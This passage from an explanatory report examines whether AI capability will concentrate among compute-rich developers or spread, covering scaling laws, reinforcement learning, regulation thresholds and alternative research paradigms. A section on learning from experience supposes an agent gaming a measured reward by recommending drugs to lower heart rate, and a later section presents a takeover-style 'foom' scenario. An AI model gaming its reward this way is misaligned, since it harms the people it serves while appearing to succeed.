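Loss is also an average over everything the model reads, so a small difference in loss can reflect a large difference in ability. In the paper's example, few tokens require arithmetic, but a model must learn it properly to predict those tokens. Suppose that one token in a thousand requires arithmetic, and that learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 3 to 0. Two models that differ only in this skill would then differ by just 0.003 in average loss. The gap in year ten is nearly 30 times that size.

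CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly said in 2023 that small improvements in performance may "unlock" valuable or risky capabilities. But it also gave the example of one model for which an extrapolation suggested that a billion-dollar version would pass about 80% of a test and a trillion-dollar version 90%. Users had already beaten both figures by applying existing models more inventively.

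Small gains can be worth a lot of money too. Forethought argues that financial returns might grow faster than technical measures of quality. If doubling investment more than doubled revenue, a few firms would each invest as much as they could, even if the scaling law showed steeply diminishing returns.

### Which measures converge

Test scores seem to reflect ability more directly than loss does. In the paper, scores on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls. The gap in scores between the leader and the small developer therefore starts small, widens and then closes. But the gap has to close eventually on any test with a maximum score, because a model at 99% can't be far ahead of one at 95%.

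The follow-up paper proves this as a theorem. If a measure has an upper limit and never falls as compute grows, the two developers' scores converge because both approach that limit. If a measure has no limit, the scores converge only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (given some mild conditions on how smoothly it grows). For a measure that grows with log C, the leader's advantage after t years is t · ln(3.57), which increases every year. For one that grows with log log C, the advantage settles at a constant, about 0.66 with the paper's growth rates. Very few useful measures grow more slowly than log log C.

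The same skill can be measured in both ways. Chess programs may keep getting stronger for as long as people add computing power, so the strongest program can keep extending its lead over the others. But a cheap phone can already beat any human, so people no longer need a big budget to build a program that beats the world champion, though they still need one to win a tournament between programs.

Likewise, a model that goes from 99% to 99.9% reliability gains less than one percentage point but fails a tenth as often. Under the scaling law, the ratio between the two developers' reducible losses never stops growing. The small developer's reducible loss is 1.9 times the leader's when the absolute gap between them peaks, and 7.2 times the leader's in year ten, when that gap has shrunk by more than half. People who care about the number of failures rather than the percentage of successes may see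 little convergence.

### Longer tasks prolong the lead

The paper includes a simple test of multi-step work, in which a model's chance of getting p answers right in a row is its test score raised to the power p. With p at 2 or 5, the leader's advantage lasts longer than on single questions, but its peak is smaller. The paper attributes the smaller peak to its data, in which no model scored above 80%, so even the best model would complete five steps only about 33% of the time.

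Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around and ask how long a task a model can finish. If each step succeeds with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing one of about 693 steps. This improvement hardly shows up on a test of single questions, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times longer.

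They then tested models on a deliberately easy task that needed no outside knowledge or planning. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn it had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones.

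The experiment also showed a limit of the formula, which assumes constant accuracy per step. Models became more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Making models bigger didn't fix this, but training them to reason before answering did. DeepSeek's V3 couldn't complete four steps in a single turn, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, completed over 100 and OpenAI's GPT-5 completed more than 2,100. Training models to reason is therefore another way, besides making them bigger, to lengthen the tasks they can complete. Small developers could use a model trained this way because R1's weights were open.

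There is less data on realistic tasks. METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose training methods stayed nearly constant. Time horizon grew roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.45. By that estimate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can handle tasks about 35% as long. The evidence is limited because it comes from two families, many of the horizons were inferred from other tests, and the curve levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

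The follow-up paper uses METR's data to show how one trend can support both sides. In its example, the leader and a fixed-budget developer both start at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023, and the fixed-budget developer improves at 55% of the leader's pace. With the paper's constants, after six years the leader can do tasks of about 120 hours and the other developer tasks of about 5 hours. On one-hour tasks, they succeed 98% and 80% of the time. After ten years the task lengths are about 14,000 and 67 hours, but the success rates on one-hour tasks are almost 100% and 97%. These figures are illustrations, and extending a trend that far is very speculative, but they show why a customer with one-hour tasks could stop paying for the best model while a customer with year-long projects could not.

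### When models learn from trial and error

Returns diminish in this model because there is a limited amount to learn from a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain about models that learn from reinforcement learning or synthetic data, since these can acquire skills beyond those in human writing. By late 2026, these methods make up a large part of developers' work. Models with similar pretraining losses can differ greatly in ability, as GPT-4o and o3 do, so a leader could have a large advantage that the formula doesn't measure.

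Reinforcement learning has diminishing returns of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring them, mostly on mathematics problems. For a given model and set of problems, the pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (Rmax − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R0 is the pass rate before training and Rmax is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. The convergence argument depends on a ceiling, because it means that a leader that keeps training the same model on the same problems will eventually stop improving.

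But the ceiling differs between developers. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and any developer can copy that. Starting with a larger model also raised it. A large model from Meta overtook the final performance of an 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. To do the same, a small developer would have to pay for a large model or download one.

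An early lead in pretraining also seems to carry over into reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on human chess games, then trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more games improved faster during it. The same pattern appeared in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, though a model of that size is tiny by current standards.

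In most of these runs the pass rate hadn't plateaued, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it by about the same amount. As long as that continues, a developer that multiplies its compute every year keeps increasing its lead over one that doesn't. The gap would start to close only as the leaders neared the maximum pass rate, and they can move to harder problems when they get there.

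If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably, rather than teaching it new ones, then finished models should converge as pretrained models do. The evidence is mixed. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained with reinforcement learning usually did better on their first attempt at a mathematics problem, but often solved fewer problems than the original model when both had 1,024 attempts. This suggests that training narrowed the range of methods they tried. But on a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

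They also found that 12.7% of one trained model's answers used a strategy that the original model hadn't used in 16 attempts at the same question. That may overstate how much was new, since a rare strategy can easily fail to appear in 16 attempts. In chess, Shen and colleagues found that training strengthened moves the model already tended to make on easy puzzles, and sometimes brought out correct moves on hard puzzles that it had almost never made before. Reinforcement learning therefore weakens the case for convergence, but nobody has shown that it removes the limits altogether.

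### Competitors who keep improving

Gundlach and colleagues also concede, citing evidence from board games, that their argument may fail in competitive settings, where success depends on outperforming an opponent. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained programs to play Hex, a game of connecting two sides of a board, purely by playing against themselves. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), the programs' Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, rose with the logarithm of training compute. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same relationship in Connect Four and Pentago.

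Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so strength grows as a power of compute. A player of strength x beats a player of strength y with probability x / (x + y). If strength were proportional to compute, a developer with ten times its opponent's compute would win 91% of games, however good both players had become. If that ratio grew every year, its win rate would approach 100%. The advantage from extra compute disappears only when both players approach perfect play, which is possible in Connect Four but may not be in business, cyber conflict or war.

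A tiny advantage can also be enough when only the best competitor gets paid. If a government awards contracts to the developer of the highest-scoring model, a developer with a slight lead wins every time. The follow-up paper states that its theorems do not cover rewards of this kind.

### A temporary window for regulation

If small budgets do catch up, rules aimed at the largest training runs will work only for a while. Gundlach and colleagues call the period when a few large organisations are well ahead a "governance window". During it, governments can regulate a handful of companies, and trusted organisations can study powerful models and design safety procedures before everyone has such models. The researchers warn that the window also lets small groups accumulate power. They add that a safety-minded organisation could gain more research time by investing faster than everyone else, an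 argument any company could use to justify racing ahead.

The paper criticises rules based on training compute, citing thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP in the United States and 10²⁵ in the European Union as of July 2025. At the growth rates in the paper's model, a $1,000 training run would match a 2025 AI system trained with 10²⁶ FLOP about eight years later. Because of better algorithms, that run would use only about 2 × 10²² FLOP, hundreds of times below the European threshold. A regulator could lower the threshold every year, but it would soon have to monitor an enormous number of people. The paper suggests regulating data, algorithms and research breakthroughs as well, or greatly expanding the capacity to monitor. Each of these would be much more intrusive than monitoring a few data centres, and the paper doesn't work out how to do them.

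According to the follow-up paper, export controls on chips can maintain a lasting gap in abilities that have no upper limit, but can only delay a rival in reaching a fixed level. That delay can still be valuable, particularly if defenders use the time to prepare.

Dangerous uses often require only a fixed level of capability. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, further improvements may add little to the harm. If the convergence argument is right, many developers will eventually be able to build such a model. Lynch, who co-wrote the paper, told Murray that wide access to strong models "makes oversight and safety much harder". Cyberattacks are less clear-cut, because an old model may be enough to attack an unpatched system, but a defender with a much better model could find and fix the weakness first.

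## The view that new methods will open the field

The arguments for concentration and for convergence both assume that developers will keep using roughly today's methods. Other researchers expect a new method to supplement or replace them. People often conflate the claim that AI needs a new method to advance much further with the claim that this method will be cheap enough for developers who can't afford to build capable systems now. Several of the best-known critics of scaling make only the first claim, and some of them have raised a billion dollars or more to look for a new method.

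### Research with big computers

Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current boom. He later co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling because buying more chips and data brought predictable gains, while research might bring nothing. But the supply of pretraining data is finite, and Sutskever doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He concluded that "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

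Sutskever's main complaint is that models generalise much worse than people do. He compares two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and one who practises for 100 and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and today's models resemble the first. Another example is a teenager, who learns to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may explain some of that, since our ancestors needed good vision and movement for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and evolution can't have prepared them for either. Sutskever concludes that people have a better way of learning, which machines could have too.

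One possible ingredient is a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well the task is going. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before anyone grades its solution, and it learns nothing until then. A chess player who loses a piece, by contrast, knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever thinks that value functions would make training more efficient, but that developers could get the same results more slowly without them. He has ideas about the deeper problem of generalisation but declined to describe them, so nobody outside SSI can judge them.

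Sutskever argued that testing a new idea can take little computing power. AlexNet used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the 2017 transformer paper used more than 64, which he equates to about two of today's. Patel objected that researchers learned how good the transformer was only by testing it at larger and larger scales, and that OpenAI reportedly spends more on experiments each year than SSI has raised in total. Sutskever replied that the big companies divide their computing power among many products and projects, so their advantage in research is smaller than it looks. He also accepted that more computing power helps anyone who wants to build the best system.

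That interview is now a year old. Since early 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster than before and its models have produced groundbreaking mathematics, so the current approach has not stalled as Sutskever expected. His point about generalisation could still be right, because a model can reach expert level but need far more practice than a human expert.

### Small models that beat large ones

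Sara Hooker, who used to lead the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between training compute and performance has become uncertain, and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperforms Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23, also with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

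Hooker had used the same examples in an earlier essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), where she also plotted two years of submissions to a public leaderboard for open models. For each day, she counted the larger models that scored below the best model with fewer than 13 billion parameters. That number kept growing.

These comparisons are correct, but they compare parameters, and a small model can use a lot of compute. Meta trained the small Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion and BLOOM's about 0.37 trillion. Six times parameters times tokens gives:

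| Model | Released | Parameters | Approximate training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Falcon 180B | 2023 | 180 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP |

Llama 3 8B is 22 times smaller than Falcon, but it used only about five times less compute, and it used nearly twice as much as BLOOM. The older models were also too large for the amount of data they were trained on, by later standards. So the examples are good evidence that methods and data improved quickly, but weaker evidence that compute stopped mattering. Still, a fivefold reduction in compute in a year is large. At the chip prices that Denain and Wu assume, the Llama run would cost roughly $1 million to $4 million, which a national laboratory could afford.

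Hooker also argues that scaling laws reliably predict pretraining loss but not what a model will be able to do. Lourie, Hu and Cho, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data on how performance at particular tasks changes with scale and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could completely change the pattern. A huge training run is therefore a riskier investment than the smooth loss curve suggests, though it could still produce large gains that were hard to predict.

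Hooker attributes much recent progress to techniques that add little training compute. Developers taught models to follow instructions, had them reason step by step, let them look things up, and trained them on the outputs of stronger models. She expects future gains from inference compute, synthetic data tailored to a model's weaknesses, and better ways for people to work with AI.

She also complains that the need for compute "marginalized academia from meaningfully participating in AI progress", as quoted in the blog post *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. She says breakthroughs became concentrated in wealthy regions, and the companies that made them stopped publishing. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) support her point about universities in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. They found that purely academic teams had become less common in research that needs a lot of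 compute, especially on foundation models. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) add that the resources large models need have been growing faster than the compute available.

Hooker expects ideas to matter more if extra compute brings smaller improvements. Universities have plenty of people with ideas, but large firms can adopt good ideas too, so universities could contribute more without catching up to those firms.

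### Predicting the gist of a scene

Yann LeCun thinks the main problem with language models is that they learn from text. He often compares them with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the child has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each has received about the same amount of data, in text that would take a person many thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that text leaves out most of what a child learns about how objects move, fall and break.

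Video contains that information, but a model that tries to predict every pixel of the next frame spends much of its effort on things nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's alternative, which he set out in 2022 in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It makes predictions about a summary of the scene:

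Error = distance between P(E(x), a) and E(y)

Here x is what the model has seen, and y is the part it must predict, such as a hidden region of an image or the next moment of a video. The encoder E turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding. The predictor P takes the embedding of x, along with any action a the system is about to take, and predicts the embedding of y. Training reduces the error in this prediction. Because the encoder can drop unpredictable details, the model should learn more from each example.

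If the encoder gives every image the same embedding, every prediction is perfect but the model has learned nothing, a failure researchers call collapse. One common remedy is to compute E(y) with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and another is to penalise embeddings that are too alike.

A robot can also use a trained JEPA to plan. It encodes a photograph of the goal, uses the predictor to predict the results of many possible action sequences, and picks the sequence that ends closest to the goal. It carries out the first action, then plans again. No one has to define a reward or show the robot that task.

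The early results were cheap to produce. In 2023 LeCun's group at Meta trained an image model, I-JEPA, with 632 million parameters on 16 chips in under 72 hours, and it learned to classify images well from about a dozen labelled examples per category. Its 2025 successor, V-JEPA 2, learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from only 62 hours of robot recordings. Using the model, robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65–80% of attempts. Planning each action took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes with a model that generates video.

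Needing only 62 hours of robot video is impressive, but the model had already trained on a million hours of other video, about 60 times a four-year-old's waking life. The robots also performed only short tasks, worked from photographs of the goal and were sensitive to the camera's position. Language models already write software and prove theorems, and no JEPA has done anything comparable.

LeCun answers that language models' fluency hides a weak grasp of the physical world. He has also argued that their small errors compound over a long answer, as they do over the steps of a long task. That argument assumes a model can't correct its mistakes, but reasoning models often can, so it is much weaker now. The case for learning from video is stronger in robotics, where text is little help and robot data is expensive to collect.

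### Learning from consequences

David Silver's work on game-playing programs is the best evidence that a system can do without human examples. His AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) want to extend this approach to everything else. Sutton also wrote *The Bitter Lesson*. They argue that imitating people can make a system competent but probably can't take it far beyond them, and that human data doesn't contain new theorems and inventions. They also argue that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system.

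Silver and Sutton propose an AI agent that continues its reinforcement learning for months or years, whereas a chatbot mostly starts afresh with each conversation. The agent's reward would come from measured results, such as changes in a user's sleep and resting heart rate for a health assistant. The assistant could then discover advice that is better than a human expert realises, which it could never do if the expert judged its advice by whether it sounded sensible. The agent would also learn a world model and use it to plan.

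Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated another 100 million by trying to prove statements and having a computer program check each attempt. People supplied about a thousandth of the proofs, but AlphaProof needed those proofs to begin. The paper accepts this mixture and says that a small amount of human data may make a large amount of independent learning possible. Silver's company has the more radical aim of using no human data.

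Silver and Sutton expect this approach to need less human data, but they don't promise that it will need less compute. They expect the amount of data from experience to eventually far exceed the human data in today's systems, and someone has to pay to generate it. Sutskever points out that reinforcement learning can use a great deal of compute because each long attempt teaches the model relatively little.

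Mathematics and board games are also unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, because a computer can check a proof or finish a game quickly and mistakes do no harm. It may take months to find out whether a health assistant's advice worked, and its mistakes affect a patient. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning never moved beyond simulations with clear rewards to messy real problems. They reply that agents can now use computers as people do, and that the world provides many signals to learn from, such as exam results, costs, sales and energy use.

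However, a measured signal can be the wrong one to reward. An agent rewarded for a low resting heart rate, for example, might recommend drugs that lower it. The paper's solution is to let a user's feedback change how the system combines its signals, so that the reward improves with use. This sounds reasonable, but it brings back some of the human judgement the approach was meant to avoid.

Sutskever has a different doubt, about self-play. The method once attracted him because it turns compute into training data, but he told Patel that it is "too narrow" and good mainly for skills such as negotiation and strategy. Silver and Sutton propose something broader than self-play, so this objection applies more to AlphaZero than to their plan. But AlphaZero and AlphaProof are their best results, and both worked in settings where a computer could supply perfect feedback.

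### Combining networks with explicit rules

Neural networks learn patterns from examples and are often slightly wrong. Symbolic programs, such as calculators and proof checkers, follow explicit rules and are exact, but they can't handle anything their rules don't cover. A neurosymbolic system combines the two. Usually the network generates options to try, and the symbolic part works out the consequences or rejects mistakes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, calls for this combination, along with world models and a proper treatment of cause and effect, and wants AI researchers to learn more from how people reason.

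Supporters expect to save on training by writing down rules that a network would otherwise have to learn. For example, a few lines of code can add numbers of any length, while a network needs a great many examples to add long numbers reliably and may still fail on longer ones.

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, is a clear example. A symbolic engine deduces everything it can from a geometry problem. If that doesn't solve the problem, a language model adds a point or line to the diagram, and the engine tries again. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, but only 14 without the language model. The model had about 150 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and was trained on 100 million examples generated by the engine, with no human proofs. But generating those examples took 100,000 processors running for three days, so a small laboratory using this method would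 still need a lot of computing power.

Critics reply with Sutton's lesson that hand-built knowledge helps for a while and then holds back progress. Geometry also suits the method because people worked out its rules long ago, and nobody has a comparable set of rules for running a business or comforting a patient. Defenders can answer that a proof checker only checks whether the result is right, leaving the network to work out how to reach it. AlphaProof used one to learn by trial and error on a huge scale, as Sutton would recommend.

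Language models now routinely write and run code, and both sides can cite this as support. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* treats it as a tacit admission that scaling isn't enough. That may be right, but it also means the leading firms already have a simple kind of hybrid system, which they got without replacing their basic method.

### A puzzle solver for under $1,000

The most striking result from a small budget came from a single researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained a network with 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), that beat several well-known language models on a test of abstract reasoning. *Less is More* won first place among the year's papers, according to the prize organisers' report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

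The test, ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows two or three input grids with their correct outputs. The solver has to work out the rule and gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version.

Where a language model writes its answer token by token, TRM starts with a complete guess and keeps revising it. It works with the puzzle x, its current answer y and a scratchpad z, which is a set of numbers that no one needs to be able to read:

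1. The network updates z six times, each time looking at x, y and z.
2. It updates y once, using y and z.
3. It goes through both steps three times, which makes one round of improvement.
4. In training, a program compares y with the correct answer after each round and adjusts the network. The network then starts the next round from its latest y and z, for up to 16 rounds.

TRM uses the same two layers 336 times over 16 rounds, so an answer passes through the equivalent of 672 layers while the model stores only two. It improves on an earlier system, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which used two networks, with an analogy to the brain as the justification. The ARC Prize organisers had found that HRM gained most from the repeated rounds of correction and little from its two-network design.

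Jolicoeur-Martineau expected a bigger network to do better, but a two-layer network solved 87.4% of very hard Sudoku puzzles and a four-layer network solved 79.5%, with about the same amount of computation. With only 1,000 training puzzles (each in 1,000 shuffled versions), the larger network probably memorised them instead of learning a method. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects such memorisation explains why recursion works so well by comparison, but says there is no theory to support this yet.

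Training for ARC-AGI took about three days on four H100 chips, or 288 chip-hours. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, that costs between $430 and $860. The scores below are from the paper and date from 2025.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini-high | not published | 34.5% | 3.0% |
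| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not published | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion (estimate) | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Grok 4 with a custom program around it | 1.7 trillion (estimate) | 79.6% | 29.4% |

TRM's lead over most large models lasted a few months. Grok 4 was already well ahead of it, and large models have since nearly solved both tests. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 96% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 85% on ARC-AGI-2. The comparison is rough because TRM's scores come from a public set of puzzles and Gemini's from a hidden one. The organisers have moved on to ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games.

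TRM is also very narrow. Each kind of puzzle needs its own trained network, and the version that did best at Sudoku solved none of the mazes. On ARC-AGI, TRM learns a separate set of numbers for each puzzle, so it has to train on a puzzle's examples before it can answer. It produces one fixed answer and can't hold a conversation. An ordinary Sudoku program solves every Sudoku puzzle in a fraction of a second with no training, and a language model that can write code could write such a program.

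*Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), a follow-up study, says that HRM's success challenged the belief that reasoning requires massive scale. It did so for small, well-defined puzzles, but it is unknown whether the same method works for open-ended problems, and Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that nobody had yet worked out scaling laws for these networks. The work has clearly given small laboratories something to study. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), published in November, cites about ten other studies of such models, and a university can repeat experiments of this size many times.

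### Who would gain from a new method

Sutskever expects several companies to share the gains. In the past, he told Patel, one company made an advance, others scrambled to produce something similar, and competition pushed prices down. Even rivals who don't know how a new system works learn from its release that something different is possible. He expects companies to specialise, with one best at litigation and another at some complicated area of business, because each will have put a lot of compute and experience into getting good at its own field. Patel objected that if one company had a system that learned like a person, it could put copies into every job at once and combine what they learned. Sutskever called this a valid argument and countered only that his strong intuition was against it. The competition he described was between well-funded companies.

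LeCun and Silver are mostly arguing about what AI should learn from. LeCun has also long wanted companies to release their models openly, which would help others use them, but that argument is separate from his case for JEPA. Learning from experience can still be expensive even when the experience isn't human.

Hooker, who co-founded Adaption Labs, expects a wider group to benefit. She told Fortune (2026) that she wants models to learn continuously without expensive retraining. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Adaption Labs* (2026), she estimated that fewer than 5,000 people know how to train frontier models at scale. Much of what they know is which settings to use, and they pass it on like a craft. Her company's tool, AutoScientist, searches for good combinations of data and settings automatically, so that a doctor or biologist could adapt a model without years of training in AI. She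 reports that it beat the settings chosen by the company's own researchers in an internal evaluation.

Builders need compute as well as expertise, since a free tool is little use to someone who would need 10,000 chips to run it. Hooker responds that the best use of extra compute is shifting from pretraining, which needs a huge cluster in one place, to inference and other work that can be spread across many smaller sites.

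An audience member pointed out that reinforcement learning still takes a lot of chips and that good small models often learn from large ones, which somebody has to pay for. Hooker agreed that frontier models will remain large. She predicts that the leading laboratories won't make their pretrained models another four times larger with the current architecture, so builders already near that size will compete on more equal terms. This claim is much more modest than her essay's title suggests. If she is right, a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute would benefit more than a university trying to match the best model. A small team would gain mainly by adapting an existing model to a field it knows well.

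### Brain-like AI on modest hardware

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute who studies how the brain works, goes much further. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he defends a scenario that was common in discussions of AI risk a decade or two ago, in which a small team with very little compute builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or months. He expects language models to level off before then, and the breakthrough to come from a different method, closer to how the human brain learns.

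Byrnes expects modest hardware to be enough because the brain is proof that such a method exists. A person learns a language, a profession and how to do original research from far less data than a language model needs. Byrnes thinks a fairly simple learning algorithm accounts for most of this ability. He guesses that if someone discovers this algorithm, getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of further work.

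A rough calculation shows how this could affect cost. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, reviewed estimates of the brain's computing power. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match it, and gave a range of about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Thirty years at 10¹⁵ comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP, or one five-hundredth of Grok 4's training run. That much compute would cost between $1 million and $5 million at the chip prices used earlier. At 10¹⁷, thirty years would take about a fifth of Grok 4's compute, and most small builders would again be unable to afford it. Sutskever also raises the possibility that neurons do more computing than people think.

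Researchers would also have to find the algorithm, and the brain's efficiency doesn't mean it will be easy to find. They might need many large experiments, in which case a rich company would probably find it first. Byrnes can reply that even if the search is expensive, anyone with enough hardware could copy and run the algorithm once it is known. But his forecast also depends on language models levelling off, and progress in 2026 shows little sign of that.

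Byrnes regards all of this as a danger. Without a technical breakthrough in safety, he expects such a system to have no real concern for people, and he puts the probability of catastrophe at 90% (Liron and Byrnes, 2025, *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom*). A sudden jump by a small team would leave other people little time to react. Governments might not see it coming, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is only a tenth of the European Union's threshold.

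## Has AI development really split into several paths?

By late 2026, several prominent researchers had left language models to work on other approaches, and investors had given them billions of dollars. But no public evidence suggests that any company's strongest general-purpose model was anything other than a language model.

### What the leading models are made of

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind survey (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), describes the current approach as pretraining a transformer, training it further and using more compute at inference. Companies keep most details of their designs secret, so outsiders could miss a change. But a company that had replaced the whole approach would probably have told its investors and customers.

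The survey distinguishes evolutions of this recipe from paradigm shifts. Evolutions include giving a model a longer memory and letting it keep learning after release. A completely new architecture would be a shift, and a system that starts with reinforcement learning instead of text might be one too. Genewein and colleagues say researchers broadly agree that today's recipe needs additions to reach human-level AI, but they expect shifts to come mainly when evolutions stop producing improvements. If so, the progress of 2026 has probably delayed a shift. The survey's examples of what AI can now do include rewriting a 500,000-line program in another programming language in under two weeks.

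Even so, the leading firms are also exploring alternatives. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI still needs one or two big ideas, according to the publication Transformer. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, to study new architectures. Google DeepMind and Microsoft both have world-model projects.

The alternatives also have more in common with language models than one might expect from the arguments between their supporters. In *Atlas* (2026), World Labs, a startup co-founded by the computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, calls its newest world model a transformer. Meta's newest JEPA for robots is also a transformer. These models learn from different data and predict different things than language models do, but they use much the same kind of network and the same chips.

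A language model may even develop a world model by itself. Transformer describes a 2022 experiment in which a small GPT-style model, trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, formed an internal picture of the board. But in a later study, a model that gave nearly perfect driving directions in New York had an internal map full of impossible streets. The evidence is mixed, and supporters of world models can reasonably point to the second result.

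### Three ways to spend compute

Reinforcement learning and inference have changed how developers improve their models. Genewein and colleagues report that later training stages have started to use as much training compute as pretraining, and even more. Whether this is a new path depends on how developers get results from it, and so far they have mostly gotten them by spending more.

In October 2025 Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, used OpenAI's charts to estimate how much more compute reinforcement learning needs than inference for the same improvement. On a mathematics contest, 100 times more inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to raise the score from 20% to 80%. Results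 for OpenAI's next model, o3, fit this estimate, as a 10,000-fold increase across the two models raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

Ten times more reinforcement learning therefore gives about the same gain as three times more inference. Which is cheaper depends on how many people use the model. Suppose a developer has spent $10 million on reinforcement learning and wants the gain from a tenfold increase. The extra training costs another $90 million, once. Getting the same gain by letting the model reason three times as long triples the cost of every answer. Training is cheaper if the answers would cost more than $45 million over the model's life without the longer reasoning. A company with hundreds of millions of users will therefore train more, while a university laboratory will usually do better to let its model reason longer.

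Ord also estimated that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which he put at about 100 times more pretraining compute, would take roughly 1,000 times more inference compute or a million times more reinforcement learning compute. The million-fold estimate is sensitive to its assumptions because it combines two rough ratios, one based partly on Jones's experiments with Hex. Ord assumed that a given gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in reinforcement learning as in inference. If it took one and a half times as many, the estimate would fall to about 30,000.

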